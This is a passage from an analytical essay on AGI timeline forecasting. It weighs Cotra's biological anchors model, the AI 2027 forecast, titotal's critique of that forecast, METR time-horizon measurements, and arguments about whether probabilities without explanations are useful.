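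Superforecasters in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament answered questions about several of the model's inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that their answers differed substantially from Cotra's on hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. The corrected rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates that algorithms improve about 4x a year, or perhaps 6.3x if some advances help more as training runs get larger.

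### Was it only one parameter?

Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's model was sound and that its result was wrong mainly because of one bad parameter, with smaller errors in the same direction adding to the problem. He says that putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI, which is about when people in the field now expect it.

The report card doesn't quite support this. Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, and he reports what each of them does to the date at which AI could do all the work in the economy:

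| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's final average is 2030, after allowing for slower growth in the coming years and a range of scenarios. The growth rates alone move the date by about six years. Lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP alone moves it by eight. Crox derived the lower requirement from a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. If 10²⁷ effective FLOP is enough for 2.5% of the tasks, and Davidson is right about the size of the gap, then all of them would require about 200,000 times as much. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data.

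So the part that Alexander considers sound needed a correction of almost four orders of magnitude before Davidson's model gave the date he quotes. Cotra's own model has different requirements, and its growth rates may account for more of the error. But nobody can check her requirement yet, because nobody has trained a transformative model. Alexander's evidence for it is that it fits how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. The remaining distance is an impression, and he judges her median against a range of dates, the late 2020s to the 2040s, that are also forecasts.

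### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected AGI much sooner, attacked Cotra's 2020 report in late 2021, in an imaginary dialogue between himself and Open Philanthropy. He objected to the method more than to any single number. He argued that evolution and human engineers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needed is almost no help in estimating how much the other will need. Cotra's parameters, he added, might describe properties that the first AGI wouldn't have. He also suspected that psychology had influenced the result more than biology had. He cited "Platt's Law", a half-joking generalization that forecasts always put AI thirty years away, as the report had done by arriving at 2050.

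Earlier forecasts of this type fit the law only loosely. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, 22 years ahead, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040, 41 years ahead. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each said in about 2000 that it would come in the late 2020s. All three compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs per second, and didn't count the computation needed for training, which Cotra added. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates now look closer than hers. That may be luck, but it is some evidence against the view that the extra detail improved the forecast.

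Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (December 2021). He mainly argued that the report doesn't depend on AGI arriving by the route it describes. If a brute-force method becomes affordable in some year, somebody will have used either that method or a cheaper one by then. The date is therefore a soft upper limit, as he also argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra had similarly written that she expected her probabilities to be too high for years like 2025, when developers might have the computation but lack data or time for testing, and too low for years like 2075, by which time someone would probably have found another way.

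Treating 2050 as an upper limit answers the charge that Cotra ignored new paradigms, but it also weakens the forecast. A limit of 2050 is compatible with AGI in 2027, so it is little help to someone deciding what to do in 2026. The forecast's defenders also didn't consistently treat it as a limit. Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky's median was around 2060, later than the limit, because he thought that claims of such dramatic change carry a burden of proof. Yudkowsky had also disputed that the brute-force method would work at all, and if it wouldn't, it can't set an upper limit.

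The other early critics accepted more of the framework. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its apparent complexity, depended on one or two assumptions, above all that computation would keep getting cheaper as Moore's Law describes. He complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, and mentioned almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's Law but right in his broader complaint, since the estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to matter most.

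Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for the rates at which computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. With the numbers above, if growth is fixed at 3.6x, effective compute reaches the short-horizon median in 2034 and the long-horizon median in 2047. At 10.7x, the dates are 2028 and 2035. A modeler who fixes the rate at 3.6x therefore gives little weight to the years from 2028 to 2034, which a modeler who allows both rates has to take seriously. Hobbhahn's remedy, replacing the single values with ranges, takes little work and no new theory of intelligence. Cotra gave readers tools for changing her inputs, but her published result still put less than 10% on timelines as short as today's median. Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data.

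Alexander's opponents think that such repairs miss Yudkowsky's point. They argue that an estimate built from rough guesses works when each guess is within a factor of about two, as it might be for the number of car dealers in a country, but fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the answer. The amount of computation worms performed over a billion years may have no connection to the amount engineers need. In the opponents' view, averaging six such figures made matters worse, because the result looked reasonable and hid that nobody understood the figures behind it.

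Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis would hardly change the forecast. They cancel because Cotra put 35% on the three hypotheses that require less compute than medium horizon and 35% on everything that requires more. With those weights, the median of the mixture was bound to fall near the median of the medium-horizon hypothesis. The worms therefore have little effect on the overall median, but this doesn't show that the medium-horizon estimate is right, and Cotra's 30% weight on it was a judgment of plausibility.

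The critics therefore overstate the harm done by the strangest anchors, and Alexander overstates how much averaging helped. The critics have a stronger case against the compute requirement in general, which still rests on an untested analogy with the brain. Their case against the growth rates is weaker, since Cotra made an ordinary error there that better data exposed within a few years. By Alexander's account, her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, and she made them before the boom in data centers.

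In a comment on Cotra's announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, compared her framework to a climate model. He said that people shouldn't average its output with other forecasts, because it can accommodate almost any view. Someone who thinks that data will be the bottleneck, for instance, can raise the requirement. This helps two people who disagree find the input on which they differ. But if the framework is compatible with every date, the date when advanced AI arrives can only test the inputs someone chose, not the framework itself. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040 using the same framework.

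### Is test-time compute a new paradigm?

Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from a method that Cotra's parameters didn't describe. The best candidate so far is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem rather than during training. Starting in 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and the time horizons that METR measures began to grow faster.

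Alexander thinks this did change the trend, but too little to count as the change Yudkowsky had in mind. It affected a quantity that Cotra wasn't measuring, and he doubts that it matters much compared with twelve orders of magnitude. His opponents answer that GPT-5 seems to have used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If AI kept improving anyway, the cause was something other than the size of the training run, which was the quantity the model tracked. Others reply that longer reasoning gave a boost worth perhaps two years of progress, and that developers can't repeat it indefinitely because answers eventually cost more than hiring a person.

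Yudkowsky said that AGI might arrive soon by a known route, and that Cotra's model would be wrong in that case too. His case for early AGI therefore didn't depend on a new paradigm. The shorter timelines of 2026 support his skepticism about the 2050s, but they don't by themselves show that he was right about the reason. He also predicted that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would do little better than a hypothetical GPT-4. Today's systems are far better than GPT-4, but their training has changed so much that they don't really test this prediction.

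If longer reasoning made an AI system as capable at everything as one trained with, say, ten times the computation, a modeler could treat test-time compute as a multiplier, adding a factor of ten to algorithmic progress and keeping the model's structure. The gains seem to be uneven, however. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* treats improvements in mathematics and coding separately from general ones, and its author is particularly unsure how to weight the two. If the multiplier is large for programming but small for running a company, "effective compute" is no longer a single number, and the date depends on which tasks a transformative model has to do. Developers also pay for training once but for reasoning every time somebody uses the model. A system might therefore be able to do a job several years before it can do it for less than a person's wage. Cotra's inequality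 doesn't account for that delay because it covers only the cost of training.

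## How have newer models and scenarios of AI progress fared?

Newer models of AI progress mostly start from what AI systems can already do and how quickly that is changing, rather than from the comparison with the brain that Bio Anchors relied on. The best-known model accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, an AI system takes over a leading company's programming in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

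*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind that date. The model forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". An AI system qualifies if the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

### From a time horizon to a date

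The model follows the time horizon at 80% success on METR's software tasks. The horizon starts at 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The median doubling time is 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months METR measured for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it measured for the last part of that period. Lifland gives a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% longer.

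The two forecasters then guessed how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. Jurkovic's median is about a month and a half of working time. Lifland thinks six months would be enough on real work, but he requires ten years on METR's tasks because real projects give less feedback and the people METR timed were often new to the code. Lifland's 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years.

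Jurkovic's requirement is almost exactly ten doublings away, because 15 minutes × 2¹⁰ is 256 hours and a working month has 160. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, ten of them take 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

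For ten doublings this is 29.3 months, which ends in August 2027.

| Horizon at 80% success | Doublings | Months, constant doublings | Months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours (Jurkovic's requirement) | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland's requirement) | 16.3 | 73 | 36.9 |
| 262,000 hours | 20 | 90 | 39.5 |
| Any length at all | no limit | no limit | less than 45 |

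0.9ⁿ is always above zero, so the total is always below 45 months. If doubling times shrink this way, the horizon therefore passes every finite length within 45 months, the time that ten doublings would take at a constant rate.

When doubling times shrink, the required horizon hardly affects the forecast date. Lifland requires a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic does, which adds 28 months if doubling times are constant but less than 8 if they shrink. Both of their medians from the version of the model with shrinking doubling times fall in 2027.

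The model then adds four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are better than their released ones. It also assumes that AI speeds up its own development and that algorithms account for half of all progress. Lifland's median estimate is that algorithms will improve 8.5 times as fast as in 2024 once the superhuman coder arrives, so progress accelerates even in the version with "constant" doublings.

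Lifland puts more weight on a second version, which treats the difference between benchmarks and real work as a series of gaps. AI systems first reach the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then reach a horizon of about a month. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps after that, at the 2024 rate of progress, are 3 months to cope with large codebases, 6 to work without automatic feedback, 1.4 to run several projects at once, 1.7 to learn the company's specialties and 6.9 to become fast and cheap. He adds 5.5 months for anything he has overlooked.

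Forecasters from FutureSearch filled in the same list. Their medians for these six gaps add up to about 62 months, compared with Lifland's 24.5, and their date was 2032 instead of 2028. They warn in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that forecasting inside a framework makes it hard to consider every factor. *Comments on AI 2027* records a related objection, that people who forecast this way keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. It answers that earlier benchmarks were generally more obviously far from the goal, but concedes that people once thought a program would need general intelligence to solve chess. Because of that exception, the answer is a weak reason to think this list is complete.

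### What titotal found

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the model and its roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The strongest objection was to the accelerating curve. When a Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. If each doubling took the same amount of time and nothing else sped up progress, the lower start alone would have added more than 13 years.

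Lifland answers that anyone who starts with such a short horizon should also lower the chance of acceleration, since the arguments for acceleration apply mainly to long tasks. That is reasonable, but the published simulation didn't link the two. He later changed it so that acceleration becomes more likely as the horizon grows.

titotal accepts that a curve can be useful for a few years even if it eventually reaches infinity. His complaint is that the authors gave little reason for this curve and none for the figure of 10%, to which they attached no uncertainty. They had suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week, because the longer tasks need few new skills. titotal doubts this for language models, which have far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. Another of their arguments pointed the wrong way. They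 had noted that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. If so, the older models existed well before their release dates, and progress has been slower than a graph of release dates suggests. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

The model also fits the past poorly. titotal applied the model's formula for AI's help with research to past years and found it implied that AI progress should have been about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had sped up work on algorithms by 3 to 30%. METR's 11 data points were also too few to show how the curve would continue. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and both matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other reaches a horizon of a few months.

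Some of titotal's findings were about presentation. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it, and the forecasters had set the date by judgment. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologized when he found their dates in a table. The authors had also widely shared a graph as AI 2027's forecast, but it didn't come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and conceded his point about the graph. They also agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and Lifland's revised model still gave this a chance of roughly 25 to 40%. They think nobody can yet test every part of such a model unless the model leaves out factors that matter. titotal would rather leave those factors out, or make plans that don't depend on a date.

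Other readers took positions in between. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that the critic sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the critique phenomenal but defends using imperfect models. Its author had already set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero in his own runs of the model.

The critique's objection about how much AI speeds up research held up best. In their reply, the authors said that they hadn't had time to study it closely and that the speedup seemed reasonable to them. In December 2025 they reported a bug in the calculation of that speedup. Halfway to the superhuman coder, work on algorithms was supposed to go 1.87 times as fast as in 2024, but the code used 3.06. The error made Lifland and Jurkovic's median about nine months too early.

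### The successor model

Lifland had revised the model before the critique appeared. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simpler version, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the version with gaps. The largest change was allowing for diminishing returns, so that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both versions in December. It extrapolates the time horizon as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time, so the horizon grows more slowly if companies run short of chips or money. It also accounts for the computing power researchers need for experiments and treats "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from coding. Its first milestone is an "automated coder" that could replace a company's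 entire programming staff.

With median settings, the old model (with shrinking doublings) gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
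| Counting the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

The authors say better modeling changed their views more than new evidence did. Most of the delay therefore came from reconsidering assumptions they could have questioned in April. This is a serious weakness in the 2025 model, and it suggests that the 2031 date could also change a lot. But outsiders could find mistakes only because the authors had published their assumptions and code. Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 since late 2022, mostly without a model of this kind, so there was no code to check for bugs.

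Lifland's own judgment may also have done better than his model. In April 2025, his preferred version of the model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. He predicted 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks closer, but he bases this on a later model, not on an outcome.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) questions whether the successor model's extra detail helps. The successor has 33 parameters, while METR's model has 8. In the larger model, the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier could by itself move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reports a smaller effect with his settings. Switching to a constant doubling time delays his automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also shortens the doubling time to the roughly four months seen since companies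 began to train heavily by trial and error, the date moves to 2030.

### How the authors' dates moved

Both men had moved a long way before AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, and he cut it to 2050 in 2022 after underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the later changes:

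| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland had just moved earlier because of draft models and high RE-Bench scores |
| February 2025 | 2028 | | The argument from benchmarks and gaps |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The finished models gave Lifland 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
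| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | Broad agreement with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo saw slower progress than in the scenario; Lifland had early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments by judgment |

The authors had never been confident of 2027, although newspapers reported in early 2026 that they had postponed a doomsday confidently set for that year. It was one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder in their models, but a distribution with a long tail can have a median well after its peak. In Lifland's revised simple version, for example, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was February 2029. Several of the articles exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. The authors had caused some of the confusion by putting 2027 in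 the title, and they decided against rewriting the story for a later year because it would have taken too long.

The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. It put the current doubling time of METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would shorten his timelines if the horizons kept growing at their recent pace, although he expected their growth to slow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the dates slightly earlier still. The automated coder hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet tell which revisions were improvements.

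### Where the measurements stop

METR's time horizons allow a rough check of the 2025 model. The record at 80% success in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 3.6 doublings above 15 minutes. Without AI's help with research, the model reaches that length in July 2026 if the doubling time is constant and, if it shrinks, in May, the month METR published the figure. But a constant doubling time of 3.9 months would fit equally well, and METR has revised its tests since 2025. With AI's help included, the model predicted much faster growth than occurred. In titotal's reconstruction, Jurkovic's accelerating curve passes his requirement of about 250 hours in mid-2026.

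METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its result for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos, at 50% success, was already "at least 16 hours". The two curves of the 2025 model are only four months apart at a horizon of 8 hours and almost 16 months apart at 256 hours, so METR's measurements become unreliable before they can show the most important difference between the curves. Longer tasks cost more to build, and METR has to pay people to spend days or weeks on each one. Kokotajlo foresaw this problem in December and worried that by 2027 nobody would be able to tell steady growth from a horizon accelerating towards infinity. He would rather extrapolate how much faster programmers work with AI, but there was no long series of good studies to use.

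A horizon also depends on which tasks the tester chooses. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the horizon at 50% success is about 20 times as long on one class of easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. At four months per doubling, a 20-fold increase takes more than 17 months. Anyone who uses a horizon to predict when AI will replace programmers therefore has to decide how much of a programmer's work is easy to check.

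### Scenarios as world-models

A scenario presents a world-model as a story. Kokotajlo wrote his first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, when his median forecast for AGI was about 2029. It covers the years up to 2026, and he has said he based it almost entirely on intuition. The AI 2027 website says the scenario got many things wrong but 
anticipated, more than a year before ChatGPT, restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the 2021 scenario's publication date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

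Alexander helped to write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge of its predecessor. People also remember this story because its predictions turned out well, and have forgotten most of the other stories about AI from 2021. Still, Kokotajlo published it in advance, so anyone can compare it with events. It is modest evidence that he understood where the field was going, but not evidence for explicit models, since he didn't use one.

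He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, which eventually became AI 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events through to the end. Writing one tests whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent. Someone can say "2027" without deciding how many chips the leading company will own by then, or what the government will do when it finds out what the company has built. The author of a month-by-month story has to answer such questions, and may discover that the date requires more chips than factories can produce. A story that starts in 2025 also makes claims that critics can check that year, while a median of 2030 gives them almost nothing to check so early.

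All this detail makes the story as a whole very unlikely. If it contains 20 developments and each has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With 40 developments it is 1.5%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely than a bare claim, because it is easier to imagine. titotal complains that AI 2027 benefited from this, because its gripping story and technical-looking model each made the other seem more solid. He has seen people base life decisions on AI 2027.

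A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without believing that it will follow any particular script. But since AI 2027 was almost certain not to come true exactly as written, a grader has to assess how close it came.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later raised to nearly 75%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the coder would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in November 2027. This conversion is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over research, and a shortfall in 2025 could delay that acceleration or prevent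 it.

On these figures, AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress, but not wildly. Most of the crowds and experts in the earlier tournaments had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. AI 2027's authors published a result that counted against them, which makes it less likely that they deliberately flattered their own forecast.

Grading one's own predictions has other problems. Graders already know the results when they decide which statements count as predictions and how much weight each one gets. A single average can hide one measure that barely moved and another that advanced faster than the scenario predicted. The figure for 2025 isn't fixed, since it rose from 65% to nearly 75%. And because the scenario attached no probabilities to its events, nobody can give it a Brier score to compare with the Community Prediction's.

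A pace is also hard to interpret without another forecast to compare it with. One useful baseline would be a forecast from April 2025 that simply extended every trend at its existing rate. If that forecast had come closer to the results than the scenario did, the scenario's details would have added nothing to its accuracy. An outside grader could make this comparison using a list of predictions fixed in advance.

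### Who tests the models?

RAND's April 2026 report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that this kind of checking is rare across the field. AGI forecasters have few resolved predictions to judge their calibration by, and hardly anyone has validated the influential models except the teams that build them. The report recommends that critics challenge the models' core assumptions, that modelers publish how much each input changes the result, and that someone systematically compare predictions with outcomes. It argues that models that shape policy and investment should be scrutinized as closely as climate and economic models, by institutions independent of the companies whose future the models predict.

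Independent evaluation is hard to find in such a small field. Kokotajlo and Cotra gave feedback on RAND's report. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, which RAND's researchers then checked and revised. The most thorough test of the AI 2027 model so far came from titotal, who did it in his spare time.

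## Is a probability without an explanation enough?

titotal could find mistakes in the AI 2027 model because its authors had published their assumptions and code. Someone who doubts the Community Prediction on weakly general AI has much less to examine. Metaculus shows a distribution and some comments, and most of the people behind the number probably never wrote down why they chose it. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants the number for.

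### What can a reader check?

*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, from 2024, argues that even the best forecasters' predictions reach the public without a full explanation. That March, Google DeepMind published its tests for dangerous capabilities, with probabilities from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy. DeepMind's paper reported substantial disagreement among the forecasters and listed a few of their differences, but contained no complete argument or model. In the same month, 50 superforecasters assessed the origins of Covid-19, and ten dissented from the majority. Readers learned that the group had used base rates, scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but not what any of these were, so they couldn't tell which evidence had divided the group.

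The essay also cites Ben Landau-Taylor of the research firm Bismarck Analysis, who had just published "Probability Is Not a Substitute for Reasoning". He argues that researchers know a good deal about the conditions under which combining forecasts is useful, and that predictions of AGI's arrival are very far from meeting them.

Missing reasons can also make the combined probability worse. A FutureSearch employee gives the example of a president whose advisers each say there is about a 70% chance that a terrorist leader is in a certain place. Suppose there are four advisers, and each would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. If they relied on four independent sources, the president should multiply the odds, which gives (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of 97%. If they all read the same report, the probability is still 70%. The median is 70% in both cases, so the president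 needs the advisers' reasons to tell which case applies.

Defenders of unexplained probabilities can point out that people rely on weather forecasts without seeing the equations. If a forecaster has been well calibrated so far, her next 70% deserves some trust even if she can't explain it. The FutureSearch essay argues that election odds, another common example, mostly satisfy curiosity, because a campaign deciding where to spend its next advertising dollar needs a model of the voters. But it concedes that a sudden shift in an unexplained forecast can be useful, and that many people noticed when Metaculus's forecast on AGI moved.

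A track record helps much less with rare events. In its essay, FutureSearch doubts that even years of tournaments teach superforecasters to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, and a short calculation supports this. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster needs about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. If the true risk is 0.1%, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 questions is still 26%. Nuño Sempere describes a related problem in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then people who say 0% will score better than those who say 2%.

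Explanations also have a weakness, since the reasons a forecaster publishes may not be the ones that produced her number. In the comments on Scott Alexander's 2026 post about Bio Anchors, one reader suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra later moved her date in the same direction as the people around her, and attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Alexander answered that the lack of other studies had left her little room to choose, and that anyone can make this accusation about any claim.

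Nobody can establish Cotra's motives, but because her report is public, critics could find the input that was most clearly wrong. For questions that resolve within a year or two, a good track record is probably better evidence than a good explanation. There is no comparable record for the arrival of AGI, so readers have to rely mostly on the explanation.

### Would new concepts help more than better numbers?

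Another comment on Alexander's post argues that most of the work in forecasting is finding interesting questions, and that calibrated answers to them matter less. On this view, coming up with the concept of AGI was far more valuable than almost any estimate of when it will arrive. People living before the Industrial Revolution would have gained little from guessing when it would begin, and more from asking what it would look like and which industries would benefit first.

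Recent history gives this argument some support. Sempere points out that observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that had long studied the dangers of advanced AI), failed to foresee the rise of large language models. A platform can't collect forecasts about something nobody has thought of. Eli Lifland takes a similar view in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 post by a former top forecaster on Manifold. Lifland changed what he works on because he is much more excited about deep work that introduces new frameworks than about combining many people's quick answers.

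A new concept is hard to score and easy to reinterpret afterwards. In a review of futurists' predictions quoted by Sempere, Dan Luu found that the poor predictors applied a few big ideas to everything, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, and generally did badly whether or not the ideas were right. They picked out predictions that had come true, or that sounded vaguely like something that had, and used them to promote their next ones. The more accurate predictors knew their subjects in depth and tended to learn from their errors. This supports the case for deep research, but it also shows why someone has to score predictions.

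Once someone has described a new phenomenon, others can often turn it into a question. In AI 2027, robots have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030. The post on funding includes an offer to bet that they will occupy less than 20% of the world's oceans by the end of 2032. Lifland replied that he also thought a robot economy that large was unlikely by then, and put the chance at about a third. That is still an extraordinary forecast, and the scenario alone would not have shown how likely he thought it was. The scenario supplied an idea that the proposed bet made testable, so it makes little sense to treat the two as rivals.

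### When the list of possibilities is incomplete

*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* argues that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, are too quick to put numbers on AI. The essay makes a comparison with poker. A person who knows the game can usefully estimate the chance that her opponent has a better hand. A newcomer who has never heard of a card game could also assign probabilities to whatever he thinks is going on, but he would do better to ask about the rules. The mathematical case for reasoning with probabilities assumes that the reasoner's list of possibilities includes everything that could happen, and people forecasting AGI may be closer to the newcomer.

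The essay accepts aggregate forecasts of wars over the next year, because good forecasters have a track record on such questions and future wars are likely to have the same causes as past ones. It would also accept forecasts of distant events if we understood why those forecasters do well and had reason to think that distant events work in similar ways. The author doesn't think that forecasts of AGI meet this standard, and is also skeptical of explicit models such as Cotra's.

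An incomplete list of hypotheses matters more when the forecaster is less sure that it includes the right one. Suppose she has considered several ways in which AI could develop, and together they imply a 20% chance of some event. If she is 90% sure that one of them is roughly right, they contribute 18 percentage points. The remaining 10% could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the total lies between 18% and 28%. If she is only 50% sure, the total lies between 10% and 60%, and the 20% figure is of little use to readers. Cotra set aside 10% for the possibility that none of her hypotheses was right, but she used it only for the case in which AI needs more computation than all of them allow. She gave no separate probability to the case in which AI could be built with less computation in a way nobody had thought of.

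Defenders reply that people have to act anyway, and that their actions imply odds even if they don't state them. Suppose a government can spend $1 million to prevent a possible $50 million loss. If it cares only about expected cost, it should pay when the probability of the loss is above 2%. An official who declines because nobody can put a number on such things has acted as if the probability were below 2%, and has made that judgment harder to criticize. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also argues for explicit forecasts, because they save readers from guessing whether "probably" means 60% or 90%. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander complains that he keeps getting into fights about whether one-time events that are hard to model can have probabilities at all.

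The reply works for a choice between known options, but it doesn't help somebody who has overlooked the best option or the worst danger. The economist Tyler Cowen criticized the Future Fund for such an oversight. The fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to reduce risks to humanity, yet hardly anyone connected with it foresaw that FTX would collapse and that the fund would end as a result. Cowen therefore doubted their ability to predict more distant catastrophes. Alexander parodied this as distrusting a climatologist's temperature forecasts because he failed to predict a shooting in his own neighborhood. The poker essay agrees with Cowen, because a climatologist has a detailed model of one narrow subject, while the fund's supporters claimed to compare risks of every kind and had overlooked an obvious one.

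Giving up numbers wouldn't make the list of possibilities any longer, though. Sempere accepts much of this criticism but warns against replacing probabilities with something like scenario planning. That could be worse, because planners may be even more sure that they know what is coming and have no way to notice that all their scenarios are wrong. A forecaster who gives some probability to "none of the above" at least has a number that should rise when events keep surprising her.

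### The same 20%, two different decisions

Sempere's more practical complaint is that questions about AI seldom bear on decisions people have to make. A person deciding whether to found a company can look up how often startups succeed, estimate her own chances, and compare the likely income with a salary. The first questions in Metaculus's tournament on AI progress asked how many language-processing papers would appear on a preprint server by 2030, what share of American GDP would come from software, and how much performance graphics chips would deliver per dollar. Sempere suggests asking instead whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its grants to an organization. He admits that these might make worse forecasting questions. He finds this lack of connection to decisions curious, since modern forecasting began as an attempt to make intelligence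 reports more useful to the people who act on them.

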